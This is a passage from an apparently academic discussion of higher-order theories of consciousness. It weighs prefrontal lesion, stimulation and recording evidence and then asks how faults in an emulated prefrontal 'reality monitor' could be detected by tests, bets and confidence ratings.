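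Hemispatial neglect is harder to classify. People with it ignore one side of space, and may eat from only half of a plate. It usually follows parietal damage but can follow frontal damage. Michel, in *Conscious Perception and the Prefrontal Cortex*, counts it as evidence for a prefrontal role in consciousness, since the visual system can still process much of what the patient ignores. Kozuch thinks it is a disorder of attention. If each side of the prefrontal cortex made half of the visual field conscious, damage to both sides should make people neglect both sides of space, and he points out that it does not. Kozuch's view seems stronger, although it depends partly on how one distinguishes attention from consciousness.

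### Kozuch's argument

Kozuch developed these observations into an argument across three papers. The 2013 paper defines an "integral area" as a brain area that produces the higher-order states on which consciousness depends. Kozuch argues that if a higher-order theory is true, such areas exist, the best candidates are prefrontal, and damage to them should cause striking gaps in visual experience. Because it does not, Kozuch concludes that the theory is probably false. In the 2021 paper, Kozuch describes the gaps that the theory predicts and argues that the small deficits in studies such as Del Cul's do not count as support for it.

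Kozuch (2023), in *A Legion of Lesions*, extends the search beyond the prefrontal cortex to the posterior cingulate cortex, the insula and the region where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, partly to answer the objection that the higher-order thoughts are somewhere else. Damage to these areas can impair memory, attention, hearing, the feeling of pain or the ability to understand other people's beliefs, but he found no reports of it removing conscious vision. This is a problem for Gennaro, whose preferred areas are among those Kozuch added. It also raises doubts about the suggestion that the insula compares a "reality signal" with a threshold.

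The 2023 paper also argues that doctors would have noticed gaps in patients' experience. They usually ask patients with brain damage to describe any problems, then to copy drawings, arrange blocks and name colours. A patient with such gaps would either fail these tasks or succeed while insisting that they could not see, and both would attract attention. Kozuch estimates that losing even a tenth of one's visual experience would be conspicuous. In a 1923 review of 200 patients with prefrontal damage, Erich Feuchtwanger found only two with perceptual deficits.

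Brian Odegaard, Robert Knight and Hakwan Lau defended prefrontal theories against Boly and colleagues in a companion article, *Should a Few Null Findings Falsify Prefrontal Theories of Conscious Perception?* They argued that patient A's surgeon had left some prefrontal cortex in place, whereas Boly and colleagues call the removal complete. Michel adds that anyone who lost the entire region would probably die or be too ill to test, so the published cases are biased towards milder damage.

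Evidence from monkeys gives this reply some support. According to *A little history goes a long way*, Nakamura and Mishkin damaged the frontal and parietal cortex on one side of the brain and cut off the other side's frontal and parietal cortex from visual signals. The monkeys behaved as if they were blind, although they still had visual cortex. But the operation also isolated parietal areas, and it may have left the visual cortex unable to guide movement. Higher-order theories predict a loss of conscious sight but some remaining ability to respond, whereas the monkeys had apparently lost both.

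The reply that the damage was incomplete explains why patient A was not totally blind, but partial damage should still cause partial loss. Heath's three dorsolateral patients are especially hard to explain this way. A theorist can say that other prefrontal areas were enough for consciousness in these patients, but must then give up the claim that the dorsolateral cortex, the favourite candidate, is necessary. Michel concedes that supporters of prefrontal theories "don't have a good idea" of which parts of the region matter, and this vagueness limits what any single lesion can show.

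A more promising reply is that prefrontal representations are redundant. If each prefrontal neuron contributes to many representations, and each representation involves many neurons, then losing a third of the neurons might make every representation slightly noisier without deleting any. People would see normally in daylight but have trouble with a masked letter, which is what Del Cul and colleagues found. The theory can therefore accommodate moderate lesions with little difficulty. Redundancy cannot explain conscious vision in a patient who has lost nearly all of the prefrontal cortex, unless the small part that remains can support all the representations.

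Plasticity, the brain's ability to reorganise itself after an injury, could fill that gap. Kozuch objects that recovery in adults is rarely complete, and that defenders of strong prefrontal plasticity mostly cite a single study, by Bradley Voytek and colleagues in 2010. Fleming's team also tested its patients at least six months after surgery, and about two years after on average, and their perceptual metacognition was still only about half as good as that of healthy people. Plasticity could have restored their experience while leaving their judgements about perception impaired, but nothing in the data suggests that it did.

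The remaining reply is that the tests were too insensitive. Patients can be unaware of large deficits. In studies of people who had lost half their visual field after a stroke, between 19 and 88 per cent did not realise it, with the higher figures mostly coming from tests soon after the stroke. Michel expects such unawareness to be especially common after prefrontal damage, because noticing a deficit takes metacognition. On higher-order theories, there is also another reason patients may not notice that a representation is missing, which is that lacking the thought "I am seeing red" is different from having the thought "I am no longer seeing red".

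This is a fair criticism of cases that rely on what patients happened to mention. It is weaker against Heath's study, because testing for blind spots normally requires patients to say when an object comes into view. Someone who had lost the higher-order states for part of the visual field should have failed to report objects there.

Michel also argues, more radically, that spontaneous reports could never count against a higher-order theory. On such a theory, a patient who reports seeing red must be aware of seeing red, so the report is itself evidence that the relevant mechanism survived. The reasoning is valid, but it makes the theory hard to test unless there is some other way to check whether the mechanism is intact. Metacognitive tests are an obvious way to check, and by that measure Fleming's patients had an impaired mechanism but apparently ordinary vision. A defender of the theory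 then has to say that judging one's own accuracy and being aware of one's own seeing depend on different mechanisms. Rosenthal can say this fairly easily, since the thought "I am seeing dots" is not a confidence rating. It is harder for Lau to say, because the monitor in his theory assesses how reliable signals are.

Together, the replies preserve the claim that the prefrontal cortex contributes to conscious sight. The claim that ordinary conscious vision needs a large, detailed and specific set of prefrontal representations is much harder to defend. Rosenthal's and Brown's theories need this second claim if they place those representations in the prefrontal cortex. They could drop that location without changing anything else, although Kozuch's survey identifies few alternatives.

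### Magnetic stimulation

Magnetic pulses can disturb a healthy brain for a few minutes, leaving it much less time to reorganise. In 2010 Elisabeth Rounis and colleagues used a rapid pattern called theta-burst stimulation, delivering 300 pulses over 20 seconds to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on each side. The twenty participants then saw a square and a diamond for 33 milliseconds, followed by a mask. They reported which shape was on the left and whether the shapes looked clear or unclear compared with other trials. The computer kept accuracy close to 75 per cent.

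After real stimulation, participants' ratings tracked their accuracy less well than after a sham procedure, while their accuracy stayed the same. Higher-order theorists have often cited this as evidence that disrupting the region affects awareness but not performance. Michel and Kozuch both say the stimulation made the shapes less visible. But Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017), in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, note that visibility ratings fell after both the real and the sham procedure. The real stimulation differed in its effect on metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well ratings track accuracy.

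Bor and colleagues twice failed to reproduce that effect. In their first experiment, they divided 90 volunteers into five groups. Four received stimulation at different combinations of prefrontal and parietal sites. The fifth, the control group, received it at the top of the head, which feels more like real stimulation than a sham does. Participants rated their confidence instead of clarity. After exclusions, 53 people remained, including 12 in the prefrontal group and 12 in the control group. Rounis and colleagues had found that prefrontal stimulation lowered meta-d′, relative to d′, by 0.4 compared with the control condition. Bor and colleagues found a difference of 0.06 in the opposite direction.

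In the second experiment, 27 new volunteers had prefrontal stimulation, and 17 gave usable data. The researchers invited people back for a control session only if their metacognitive sensitivity had changed by at least as much as the average effect in the earlier study. Seven people qualified, but four of them had improved. Six of the seven also changed considerably after the control stimulation. Nobody showed the expected combination of a decline after prefrontal stimulation and no change after the control.

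Much of the disagreement is about which data to include. The formulas for d′ and meta-d′ become unstable when someone uses one response almost always or almost never, because the values run towards infinity as a rate approaches 0 or 100 per cent. Bor and colleagues excluded anyone with a rate below 5 or above 95 per cent. Rounis and colleagues would have kept only seven of their twenty participants under that rule. Bor and colleagues found a significant difference when they restored the unstable data from their first experiment, but it came more from an unexplained improvement in the control group than from a decline after prefrontal stimulation.

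Critics objected that the design changes made the study less likely to find an effect, and that the new data showed one anyway. In *Response to Ruby et al*, Bor and colleagues say they never denied a prefrontal role in metacognition. The stimulation may be too weak at safe levels, or the prefrontal network may adapt within seconds. Such rapid adaptation would also weaken the main advantage of magnetic stimulation over lesion studies.

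The failed replication weakens the evidence for both sides. Higher-order theorists lose one of their clearest demonstrations that disrupting the prefrontal cortex affects awareness without affecting performance. Kozuch had used the same study as a case in which the higher-order mechanism was impaired and no dramatic gaps appeared. If the stimulation did nothing, the mechanism was not impaired, so the absence of gaps does not support his argument.

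Other stimulation results are more positive. Marie-Hélène Grosbras and Tomáš Paus found in 2003 that a single pulse to the frontal eye field, an area that helps direct gaze and attention, helped people detect a stimulus they would otherwise have missed. The pulse came 40 milliseconds before the stimulus, so it may have worked by preparing attention. In 2021 Veith Weilnhammer and colleagues used theta-burst stimulation of the inferior frontal cortex while people watched a display that they could see in two ways. The stimulation made their experience switch less often. This is evidence that the frontal cortex helps determine which way people see the display, but it could do that by influencing the visual cortex, without being part of the resulting experience.

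### Electrical stimulation inside the skull

Surgeons who treat epilepsy or remove tumours sometimes pass small currents through the exposed brain of an awake patient and ask what the patient experiences. Boly and colleagues report that the effects differ markedly between the back and front of the cortex. Stimulating early visual areas produces flashes of light, while stimulating later ones can produce a sense of motion. Stimulating the right fusiform gyrus can disrupt the perception of faces. Stimulating most of the frontal cortex produces no specific experience, although it can cause movements or interrupt a task.

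However, patients have occasionally had complex hallucinations after stimulation of the middle and inferior frontal gyri, though Boly and colleagues suggest that the current may have affected a wider network. Patients have also had non-visual experiences: a feeling of determination to persevere after stimulation of the anterior cingulate cortex, and intrusive thoughts after stimulation slightly further back.

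The non-relational reading implies that activating the right prefrontal pattern should be enough for an experience of red, but a crude current would not necessarily activate that pattern. Neighbouring neurons in the visual cortex represent similar things, so stimulating them together produces something meaningful, such as a flash in one place. Stimulating a patch of prefrontal neurons with unrelated roles might produce only noise.

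That explains why stimulation rarely creates visual experiences, but noise should still disrupt a patient's existing ones. On Lau's theory, a disturbed monitor might reject good signals, making things vanish, or accept bad ones. Block (2024, *What does decoding from the PFC reveal about consciousness?*) thinks this is a problem for theories with prefrontal pointers, and he seems right that it needs explaining.

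Michel again answers that researchers have relied too much on what patients volunteer. In 2005 Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues stimulated a bundle of fibres that ends in the lateral prefrontal cortex while a patient marked the middle of a line. The patient's marks shifted to one side, as they do in neglect, which nobody would have noticed without the task. Stimulation can therefore have effects that patients do not mention, but here the current went into a fibre bundle and may have affected attention. Similar tests of visibility during stimulation of the prefrontal cortex itself would be more informative.

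### Recordings with and without report

Recordings have generally been more favorable to prefrontal theories. In a 2006 experiment, Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham used visual masks to create two conditions in which people identified shapes equally well but reported seeing them more often in one than in the other. Brain scans showed a difference between the conditions only in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Because performance was the same, a stronger visual signal is unlikely to explain the difference.

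Electrodes inside the skull measure brain activity more directly than scans do. In *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* (2009), Gaillard and colleagues flashed words to patients who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. Of the 19 electrodes in the frontal lobe, 18 recorded clear responses to words the patients could see and very little response to masked words. However, the 19 electrodes came from a small number of patients.

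In such experiments, people who see something also have more to do. They may notice it, name it to themselves, decide on an answer and remember it until they can press a button. The prefrontal cortex is involved in all these tasks. No-report experiments try to remove these tasks by inferring what a person sees from an involuntary sign.

In 2014, Stefan Frässle and colleagues compared brain activity with and without reporting during binocular rivalry, in which each eye receives a different image and experience alternates between the two. If the images drift in opposite directions, reflexive eye movements reveal which one the person is seeing. When participants pressed buttons to report each switch, their prefrontal cortex was much more active than during a replay, in which the images on the screen actually alternated. When they only watched, most of this difference disappeared.

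Passingham pointed out that the comparison doesn't show that the prefrontal activity came from reporting. People consciously see the images change during both rivalry and replay, so activity that accompanies conscious seeing would occur in both and cancel out when the researchers subtract one from the other. *The No-Report Paradigm* adds that passive viewing is dull, which may weaken the signal or leave people daydreaming.

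Later recordings did find prefrontal signals without reports. Kapoor and colleagues, in *Decoding internally generated transitions of conscious contents in the prefrontal cortex* (2022), recorded from monkeys during binocular rivalry and could tell from prefrontal activity which direction of motion the animals were seeing. *The involvement of the human prefrontal cortex* (2024) describes intracranial recordings from people who were shown a faint striped pattern that they sometimes missed. Prefrontal activity was higher when they saw the pattern, and the difference appeared earlier than in previous studies, even though the design reduced the influence of preparing a movement.

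So the prefrontal cortex probably responds differently to what people consciously see, even when they have nothing to report. The recordings don't show whether this activity is part of seeing or one of its first consequences.

### Copying, pointing and decoding

Kapoor's experiment used decoding, which means training a program to work out from brain activity what a person or animal is seeing. Many researchers have treated successful decoding as evidence for prefrontal theories and failure as evidence against them. Whether decoding is a good test of these theories depends on what the prefrontal cortex is supposed to do.

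Michel distinguishes two kinds of theory. On what he calls re-representationalist theories, the prefrontal cortex makes its own copy of the content. A visual state that represents an apple may cause a conscious experience of the apple, but the experience consists of a second, prefrontal representation. On relationalist theories, the prefrontal cortex recruits the original visual state, which takes on a new role and becomes part of the experience. Brown's theory is re-representationalist if its higher-order states are prefrontal, and Lau's pointer theory is relationalist.

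If the prefrontal cortex copies content, researchers should in principle be able to decode from it whatever a person consciously sees. If it only recruits or points to content, Michel says, examining it is like looking at a light switch, which shows whether the light is on but not what is in the room. Relationalist theories predict that the prefrontal cortex must interact with the visual areas, for example by sending signals back to them.

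Block argues against treating prefrontal decoding as support for prefrontal theories, on two grounds. These theories need only pointers to the content in prefrontal cortex, so finding a full copy there would go beyond what they require. The decoded activity may also reflect thoughts about the stimulus that follow perception. A person who sees a face may think "a face", and a decoder trained on prefrontal activity could pick up that thought.

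Block applies the second point even to Kapoor's monkeys, which might have been thinking about the changing stimuli because they had nothing else to do. Theofanis Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues replied that bored monkeys are unlikely to have the same specific thought at the same moment on every trial. Michel finds this convincing but suggests a simpler alternative, that the prefrontal cortex may automatically calculate confidence in each interpretation. On Lau's theory, the monitor does something close to this, so Michel's alternative would hardly count against the theory.

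The most careful test of the decoding question so far is a large experiment by the Cogitate Consortium, reported in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025). Supporters of two rival theories, global workspace theory and integrated information theory, agreed in advance which results would count against each. Global workspace theory predicts that conscious content reaches the prefrontal cortex, while integrated information theory emphasises the back of the brain. Neither is a higher-order theory, so the results bear on higher-order theories only where those theories share a prediction with one of the two tested.

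According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the researchers could decode from the prefrontal cortex the category of what people were looking at, such as a face or a letter, whether or not it mattered for the task. They could not decode the identity of the particular item, and they could decode its orientation only with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. People presumably saw which way each face was turned, so a prefrontal copy of their experience should have included that. Global workspace theory had also predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a stimulus disappeared, which did not occur, and integrated information theory had predicted lasting synchrony within the back of the brain, which the researchers did not find.

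The consortium says that the prefrontal result challenges higher-order theories on which the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of visual experience, but not those on which it only enables content elsewhere to become conscious. A defender of the first kind can reply that decoders miss a lot, especially when neurons that respond to different orientations are mixed together. Rosenthal could also say that people's higher-order thoughts are often no more specific than "I am seeing a face". That is plausible for a glance at a crowd, but less so for a single face in plain view.

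Timing is another difficulty for copying theories. Block notes that three laboratories, including the Cogitate group, found only a few hundred milliseconds of frontal and parietal activity while people looked attentively at something for up to a second and a half. If the experience consists of the prefrontal state, it should end when that state does, but people report seeing the whole time. One research group has considered whether conscious vision is a series of brief samples that only seems continuous. A simpler explanation would be that sustained activity in the visual cortex supports the continuing experience.

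The pointer theory fits these findings better, but partly because it predicts so little about decoding. Block suggests that the prefrontal cortex might represent abstract content, such as "face" or "red", and point to the visual areas for the exact shade or angle. That would match the Cogitate results well, but the theory would also have been compatible with finding no content at all. Researchers can seriously test it only when they can say what a pointer's activity would look like and check whether experience fails without it.

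Stockart and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, review recordings made inside the human skull, which give good information about when activity occurs and precise information about where. They conclude that the results are broadly consistent with a neural basis for conscious perception in sensory areas beyond the primary ones. Lau also places the content of experience there, but argues that it becomes conscious only when a prefrontal monitor accepts it. A monitor that doesn't represent the stimulus itself would be easy to miss in a search for the stimulus's content, so these recordings count more heavily against the view that prefrontal cortex copies sensory content than against the view that it only points to it.

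## An emulation with degraded prefrontal and intact sensory cortex

Suppose engineers copy the sensory areas of a person's brain faithfully but make mistakes in the prefrontal cortex. When they show the copy a red dot, its visual model responds as the original visual cortex would have, apart from the brain's ordinary noise. Suppose also that the higher-order representations are in the prefrontal cortex, though the human evidence for this is inconclusive. Whether the copy consciously sees the dot then depends on which mistakes the engineers made, because different prefrontal faults can have quite different and sometimes opposite effects.

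A faulty prefrontal model could weaken the visual model as well, so that it would no longer work as if intact. The prefrontal cortex sends signals back to the visual areas, and *Theories of Consciousness* describes an account on which frontal activity helps to sustain activity in sensory areas. To keep the two problems apart, we can assume that the engineers supply whatever signals the visual model normally receives from the front of the brain.

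The prefrontal faults could have ordinary causes. A scan might miss the connections that carry visual signals to the prefrontal cortex, or a modeller might set a threshold wrongly. Linssen and Koene mention models that store each number in 8 bits or fewer, which saves computing power but could round a weak signal to zero.

### Five faults

In this example, a working reality monitor accepts any signal above 1. Noise has a mean of 0 and a faint red dot produces a signal with a mean of 2, both with a spread of 1. The table shows how each of five faults affects the monitor.

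| Fault | Dots accepted | Noise accepted | Monitor's d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 16% | 2 |
| Silent monitor | 0% | 0% | Undefined |
| Criterion drifted to 3 | 16% | 0.1% | 2 |
| Noisy read-out | 69% | 31% | 1 |
| Monitor stuck on | 100% | 100% | Undefined |
| Damaged planning or speech | 84% | 16% | 2 |

Higher-order thought theory has no monitor, so we have to ask how each fault affects thoughts such as "I am seeing a red dot". For self-representational views such as Kriegel's, we have to ask how each fault affects the part of a visual state that represents the state itself.

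If the monitor produces no output, all three theories imply that the copy has no conscious vision. The monitor accepts no visual state, there is no thought about any visual state, and no visual state represents itself. On Lau's theory, the copy would probably lose conscious imagery too, because the monitor also has to label an image as imagined before a person can experience it that way. If the copy saw nothing but could still picture a red dot, its fault would be narrower than a complete loss of the monitor's output.

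The copy might turn towards a moving object or guess the colour of a card correctly, but it would be unlikely to reach for a glass of water without prompting, because it would have no inclination to believe that one was there. It would probably say that it was blind, but to do so it would have to notice that it wasn't seeing. A monitor that sends no message is different from one that sends the message "nothing there". Without any message, the copy's general system for forming beliefs might fill the gap from memory, leading the copy to describe the room as it was yesterday. People fill gaps of this kind quite readily. Fleming and Dolan (2012), in *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*, describe experiments in which researchers secretly reversed people's choices between faces. The participants often didn't notice, and explained why they preferred the face they had rejected.

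Without output from the monitor, the copy might also be slow. Michel speculates that this output indicates when a signal is reliable enough for the brain to stop gathering evidence. If he is right, the copy might hesitate over things that the original would have recognised at once.

A criterion that has drifted to 3 has a milder effect. On Lau's theory, the copy would consciously see about one faint dot in six and hardly ever see a dot that isn't there. It would see ordinary, well-lit objects almost every time, so it might truthfully say that its vision was fine. Higher-order thought theory does not include a criterion, but the equivalent fault would stop weak visual states from causing thoughts about themselves. On a self-representational view, weak states would not acquire their self-directed part. The three theories therefore make the same prediction here.

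They disagree more about a noisy read-out. Suppose the visual model is unchanged, but its connection to the monitor adds random noise with a spread of about 1.7. The squares of the spreads of independent noises add, so the total noise reaching the monitor has a spread of √(1 + 3) = 2, and the monitor's d′ falls from 2 to 1. The copy now misses nearly a third of the dots and reports a dot on nearly a third of blank cards.

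The theories differ on what the copy experiences in front of a blank card. On Lau's theory, the monitor has accepted a visual state that contains only noise, so the copy experiences whatever the noise represents, perhaps a faint smudge. On Rosenthal's theory, if the fault causes the thought "I am seeing a red dot", the experience is just like seeing a real dot. On Kriegel's view, the false representation produces an experience only if it forms a single state with some actual visual activity. Otherwise the copy sees nothing and is wrong when it says it sees a dot.

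A monitor stuck in the "on" state labels noise and imagery as perception. On Lau's theory, a copy that pictured a red dot on a blank card would seem to see one there. If the monitor labeled noise as perception across the whole visual field, the copy might complain of constant static. It would say "yes" on every trial. It might also work out that something was wrong and report, like Lau and Michel's robot, that it knew the dot wasn't real but still felt an urge to believe in it.

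The prediction of higher-order thought theory depends on what is stuck. If the copy takes every visual image for an act of seeing, the result is much the same as on Lau's theory. If instead the single thought "I am seeing a red dot" never stops, Rosenthal's theory implies a lasting experience of red, even in front of a green card or in the dark. Kriegel would expect an experience when a visual state and the self-directed part form a whole, but not when the self-directed part is active alone.

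The remaining fault damages planning or speech but leaves the monitor, the thoughts and the self-representation working. All three theories predict normal visual experience. But the copy might say nothing about the dot or give up a task halfway through, so a careless observer could mistake it for a copy with a silent monitor. Some human patients later remembered what happened around them while they neither spoke nor moved.

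Engineers could distinguish the two by giving the copy another way to answer. In *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, Bayne, Seth and colleagues describe a command-following test in which researchers ask an unresponsive patient to imagine playing tennis and look for the brain activity that healthy people show when they imagine it. The engineers could ask the copy to imagine playing tennis whenever it sees red, and watch for that activity in its motor areas. A copy that had lost only its speech should be able to do this, unless its planning was severely damaged.

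### Forced choices that bypass the monitor

A silent monitor resembles blindsight only if the copy's forced guesses can use the visual model directly, without going through the monitor. Suppose a faint dot appears in one of two intervals and the copy has to say which. If its choice bypasses the monitor, it is right 92 per cent of the time under every fault in the table, provided it can still press a button.

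If the choice depends only on the monitor's verdicts, the copy picks the interval that the monitor accepted, and guesses when the monitor accepted both or neither. Its chance of being right is then

P(correct) = ½ + ½(H − F),

where H is the share of dots that the monitor accepts and F is the share of noise. This gives 84 per cent for a working monitor, 69 per cent with a noisy read-out, 58 per cent with the drifted criterion, and 50 per cent with a monitor that is silent or stuck on. On this arrangement, the copy with the silent monitor would guess no better than someone with their eyes shut.

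Fleming and Dolan describe a model by Del Cul and colleagues that supports the bypass. In this model, the brain gathers evidence for a forced choice and for a report of visibility along separate routes, which fits the results from patients with prefrontal damage. But a rival model, by Timothy Pleskac and Jerome Busemeyer, uses a single route. The brain keeps gathering evidence after making a choice, and later uses the same total to judge its confidence. Damage to that one process would impair both the choice and the confidence. These designs are hard to tell apart in a living brain, but in an emulation, engineers could cut the connection to the monitor and see whether the forced choices got worse.

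### If experience is in the sensory cortex

Theories that place experience in the sensory cortex imply that the copy's visual experience is normal, or nearly normal, in all five cases. Recurrent processing theory, for example, attributes visual experience to feedback loops among visual areas, which the prefrontal faults leave intact. The copy with the silent monitor would therefore see the red dot while insisting that it saw nothing. Integrated information theory gives the key role to the posterior cortex, according to Newen and Montemayor (2025) in *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*. It would support a similar conclusion for a damaged living brain, though not for a program on an ordinary computer. Cohen and Dennett, in *Consciousness cannot be separated from function*, oppose the idea that experience could occur apart from functions such as report, memory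 and decision. Their objection has some force here, because it is hard to say what evidence could show that the copy had an experience it could not notice, remember or mention. But it doesn't rule the experience out, since the visual state still has some functions, such as guiding the copy's guesses.

### Linssen and Koene's test batteries

Engineers who had made one of these mistakes might not know it. Linssen and Koene propose checking emulations with two batteries of tests. The first compares the model's activity with a brain's: how often the neurons fire, how long they pause between spikes, how closely they synchronise, and how the network responds to a stimulus. The second consists mainly of standard psychological tests of memory, language, planning, movement and social understanding, along with questions about the person's own memories and skills. The copy should match the original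 rather than get the highest score, so a copy of someone with dyslexia should also have dyslexia.

Overall measures of activity could easily miss a broken monitor. If the monitor's neurons make up one per cent of a region and fire at the average rate, silencing all of them lowers the region's average by only one per cent. Finer measurements might detect the loss, but Linssen and Koene point out that researchers cannot yet generally tell what spikes mean. An engineer could find an unusual pattern in the prefrontal model and not know that it was related to seeing.

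The psychological tests are well suited to detecting damaged planning or speech. The Tower of London puzzle requires people to plan several moves ahead, and the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test requires them to notice that the rule for sorting cards has changed. A silent monitor would also be easy to detect, since a copy that says it cannot see will have trouble reproducing the Rey–Osterrieth figure, a complicated drawing.

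Drawing tests could miss a drifted criterion or a noisy read-out, because the drawings are usually large and dark and stay in view. If such a drawing produces a signal with a mean of 5 instead of 2, the monitor accepts it about 98 per cent of the time with either fault. Most of these tests also contain no blank pages, so they wouldn't reveal that the copy with the noisy read-out sometimes sees things that aren't there. A better test would mix faint dots with blank cards and compare the copy's hits and false alarms with the original person's, which somebody would have to measure before the scan.

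Linssen and Koene do include a questionnaire, the Behavior Rating Inventory of Executive Function, that covers metacognition along with organisation and self-control. But a questionnaire about how someone manages tasks is a poor guide to whether they represent their own seeing. They also list two tests from consciousness research, which Bayne and colleagues explain. In one, several sequences of sounds each end with a sound that differs from the rest of the sequence, and then one sequence does not. Noticing the break in the pattern counts as evidence of consciousness. In the other, researchers play a short film, or only its soundtrack, and look for brain activity like that of healthy people following the plot.

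Both tests are designed to detect whether a patient is conscious at all, so a copy with a fault in visual monitoring could pass them by listening to the sounds and following the soundtrack, and still have no conscious sight. The AI consciousness test, which Bayne and colleagues also describe, checks whether a system spontaneously understands and uses ideas about inner experience. A copied brain would inherit those ideas from a conscious person, so it could probably use them well even if its monitor had never worked.

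Bayne and colleagues warn more generally that a test's rate of false positives depends on the population being tested. Following commands is good evidence of consciousness in a human patient but might not be in some AI systems. Nobody knows whether an emulation is more like the patient or the AI systems in this respect.

Linssen and Koene accept that no standard test battery exists, and they call even a comprehensive one "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging fidelity. They also expect people's personalities and goals to change after emulation because their situation has changed so radically, and suggest testing them immediately. A copy that says everything looks strange might have a faulty monitor or be reacting to the loss of its body.

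### Bets and confidence ratings

Confidence ratings come closer to testing the monitor. A tester can ask the copy how sure it is of each answer, or let it bet on being right. Fleming and Dolan explain that betting gives people a reason to reveal their true confidence, and it doesn't require them to talk about experience.

Suppose the visual signal has a mean of −1 for a left-tilted stripe and 1 for a right-tilted stripe, with a spread of 1, so that d′ is again 2. The copy chooses a tilt directly from the visual signal and is right 84 per cent of the time. It then bets high if the monitor's reading favours the chosen tilt by more than 1.

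| Monitor | High bets when right | High bets when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 59% | 14% |
| Noisy read-out | 56% | 39% |
| Criterion for high bets raised to 3 | 3% | 0.02% |
| Silent | 0% | 0% |
| Stuck on | 100% | 100% |

Bets are a very good way to detect the noisy read-out, because a copy with this fault bets high almost as often as before when it is right, but nearly three times as often when it is wrong. Bets are less useful for detecting the raised criterion. A copy with that fault has become extremely cautious, but its few high bets are almost always on right answers. Measures of metacognitive sensitivity are designed to exclude overall caution, so this copy could score normally if it made enough high bets for a score to be calculated.

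Tests in which a subject can decline a difficult question are less informative than bets. Newen and Montemayor describe animals that declined a memory test more often after a long delay, apparently because they could tell that they had forgotten the picture. But Fleming and Dolan point out that there is no answer to score when an animal declines, and no separate measure of confidence when it answers, so the tester cannot compare accuracy with confidence on a single trial, as bets allow.

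It is much less certain that poor betting shows a lack of conscious sight. Michel suggests that the brain reuses the reality monitor's computations to produce confidence, so any signal the monitor misses would also fail to affect confidence. He cites experiments in which healthy people could not adjust their confidence for evidence they had perceived only unconsciously. *HMeta-d* similarly calls it plausible that damage to higher-order representations explains why patients with blindsight lack both visual experience and insight into their own accuracy.

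Rosenthal disagrees, and in a 2026 encyclopedia entry distinguishes higher-order awareness from metacognition, because someone can be aware of a state without being able to assess it, and can monitor thoughts unconsciously. For example, when the solution to a problem suddenly occurs to someone who has stopped thinking about it, Rosenthal infers that the person was unconsciously checking possible steps for relevance. On this view, a copy could see every stripe consciously and still bet badly, or bet well on stripes it did not consciously see.

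*Visibility Is Not Equivalent to Confidence in a Low Contrast Orientation Discrimination* concludes that people sometimes know that they answered correctly without knowing that they saw the stimulus. *Deflating inflation* criticises Yoshiaki Ko and Hakwan Lau's account of blindsight for assuming that confidence ratings and yes-or-no responses reveal what patients experience. Behaviour after mistakes is no better a measure because, according to *Metacognition*, people can adjust to their errors without reporting them. A tester should therefore ask the copy separately whether it was right and whether it saw anything, and treat a mismatch as a reason to investigate the monitor, not as proof that the monitor has failed.

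### What the copy says about itself

On Rosenthal's theory, the copy's own reports should be better evidence than its bets. Rosenthal (2008) argues in *Consciousness and its function* that reporting a state means expressing the thought that one is in it. If the copy sincerely says "I am seeing a red dot" without having consciously worked this out from other clues, it has the kind of thought that makes a state conscious. Rosenthal therefore expects consciousness and reportability to occur together unless something independent, such as damaged speech, blocks the report.

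This argument works only if the words express a higher-order thought. In a damaged copy, the visual model might trigger the phrase "a red dot" directly, and the phrase would then describe the card, not the copy's seeing. If engineers trained a speech module on recordings of the original person, it might add "I am seeing" only because the person often said it. We can't tell from the content of a single sentence which of these processes produced it.

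Denials are also unreliable, because people may be reluctant to report faint experiences. *Dissociating Perceptual Confidence from Discrimination Accuracy Reveals No Influence of Metacognitive Awareness* points out that this makes it hard to prove that people are completely unaware of something they can identify. *The nature of blindsight* reviews the dispute over this problem in patients, and the same doubt would apply to a copy that denied seeing the dot.

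An emulation allows a controlled comparison that nobody can run on a person. Engineers can save its state, show it a dot, then restore the saved state and show it the same dot with one change to the monitor. If they also reuse the same random numbers and hold the feedback to the visual model fixed, the activity in the visual model will be identical both times, so any difference in what the emulation reports must come from the monitor. This would show which part of the emulation controls its reports, but not whether that part also controls its experience.

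Linssen and Koene recommend checking the simulation itself in a similar way, by running alternative versions with different settings. The engineers could check their tests this way too. If they deliberately silence the monitor and a test's score does not change, that test cannot detect a silent monitor.

They might also look for a change in how the copy represents what it sees. Yang predicts that when a person can report a stimulus, brain activity shifts from a graded form, in which slightly different reds produce slightly different patterns, to a form in which they are all represented as "red". This shift should be weaker or absent when the person cannot report the same stimulus. Engineers could measure it precisely in an emulation. However, Yang expects it mainly in the temporal cortex, and presents it as a mark of access to information rather than an explanation of experience. Higher-order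 representation also requires more than sorting reds together, since "red" still describes the card and not the copy's perception of it.

### Rosenthal on the function of consciousness

Suppose the copy passes every ordinary test, does the original person's job and gets on well with their friends. On Rosenthal's view of what consciousness is for, this is weaker evidence than it seems that the copy is conscious of what it sees.

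Rosenthal distinguishes the effects of a mental state from the effects of its being conscious. The belief that it is raining, together with a desire to stay dry, makes someone take an umbrella. The belief has this effect because of its content, which would be the same if the belief were unconscious. Rosenthal argues that reasoning, planning and deliberate action depend on such effects of content, and that making the states conscious adds little of use. Even correcting a mistake in a long chain of reasoning need not involve any higher-order thought, since the mistake will conflict with other beliefs and the conflict can lead to a correction.

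Rosenthal also appeals to experiments by Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues, in which people made better complicated consumer choices when they had not deliberated consciously, although conscious deliberation helped with simple ones. He also appeals to Benjamin Libet's experiments, in which the brain activity that starts a simple movement began before people were conscious of deciding to move. Rosenthal takes that activity to be the decision itself, which becomes conscious only after it has started the movement. The results are open to other interpretations, but the argument from content does not depend on them.

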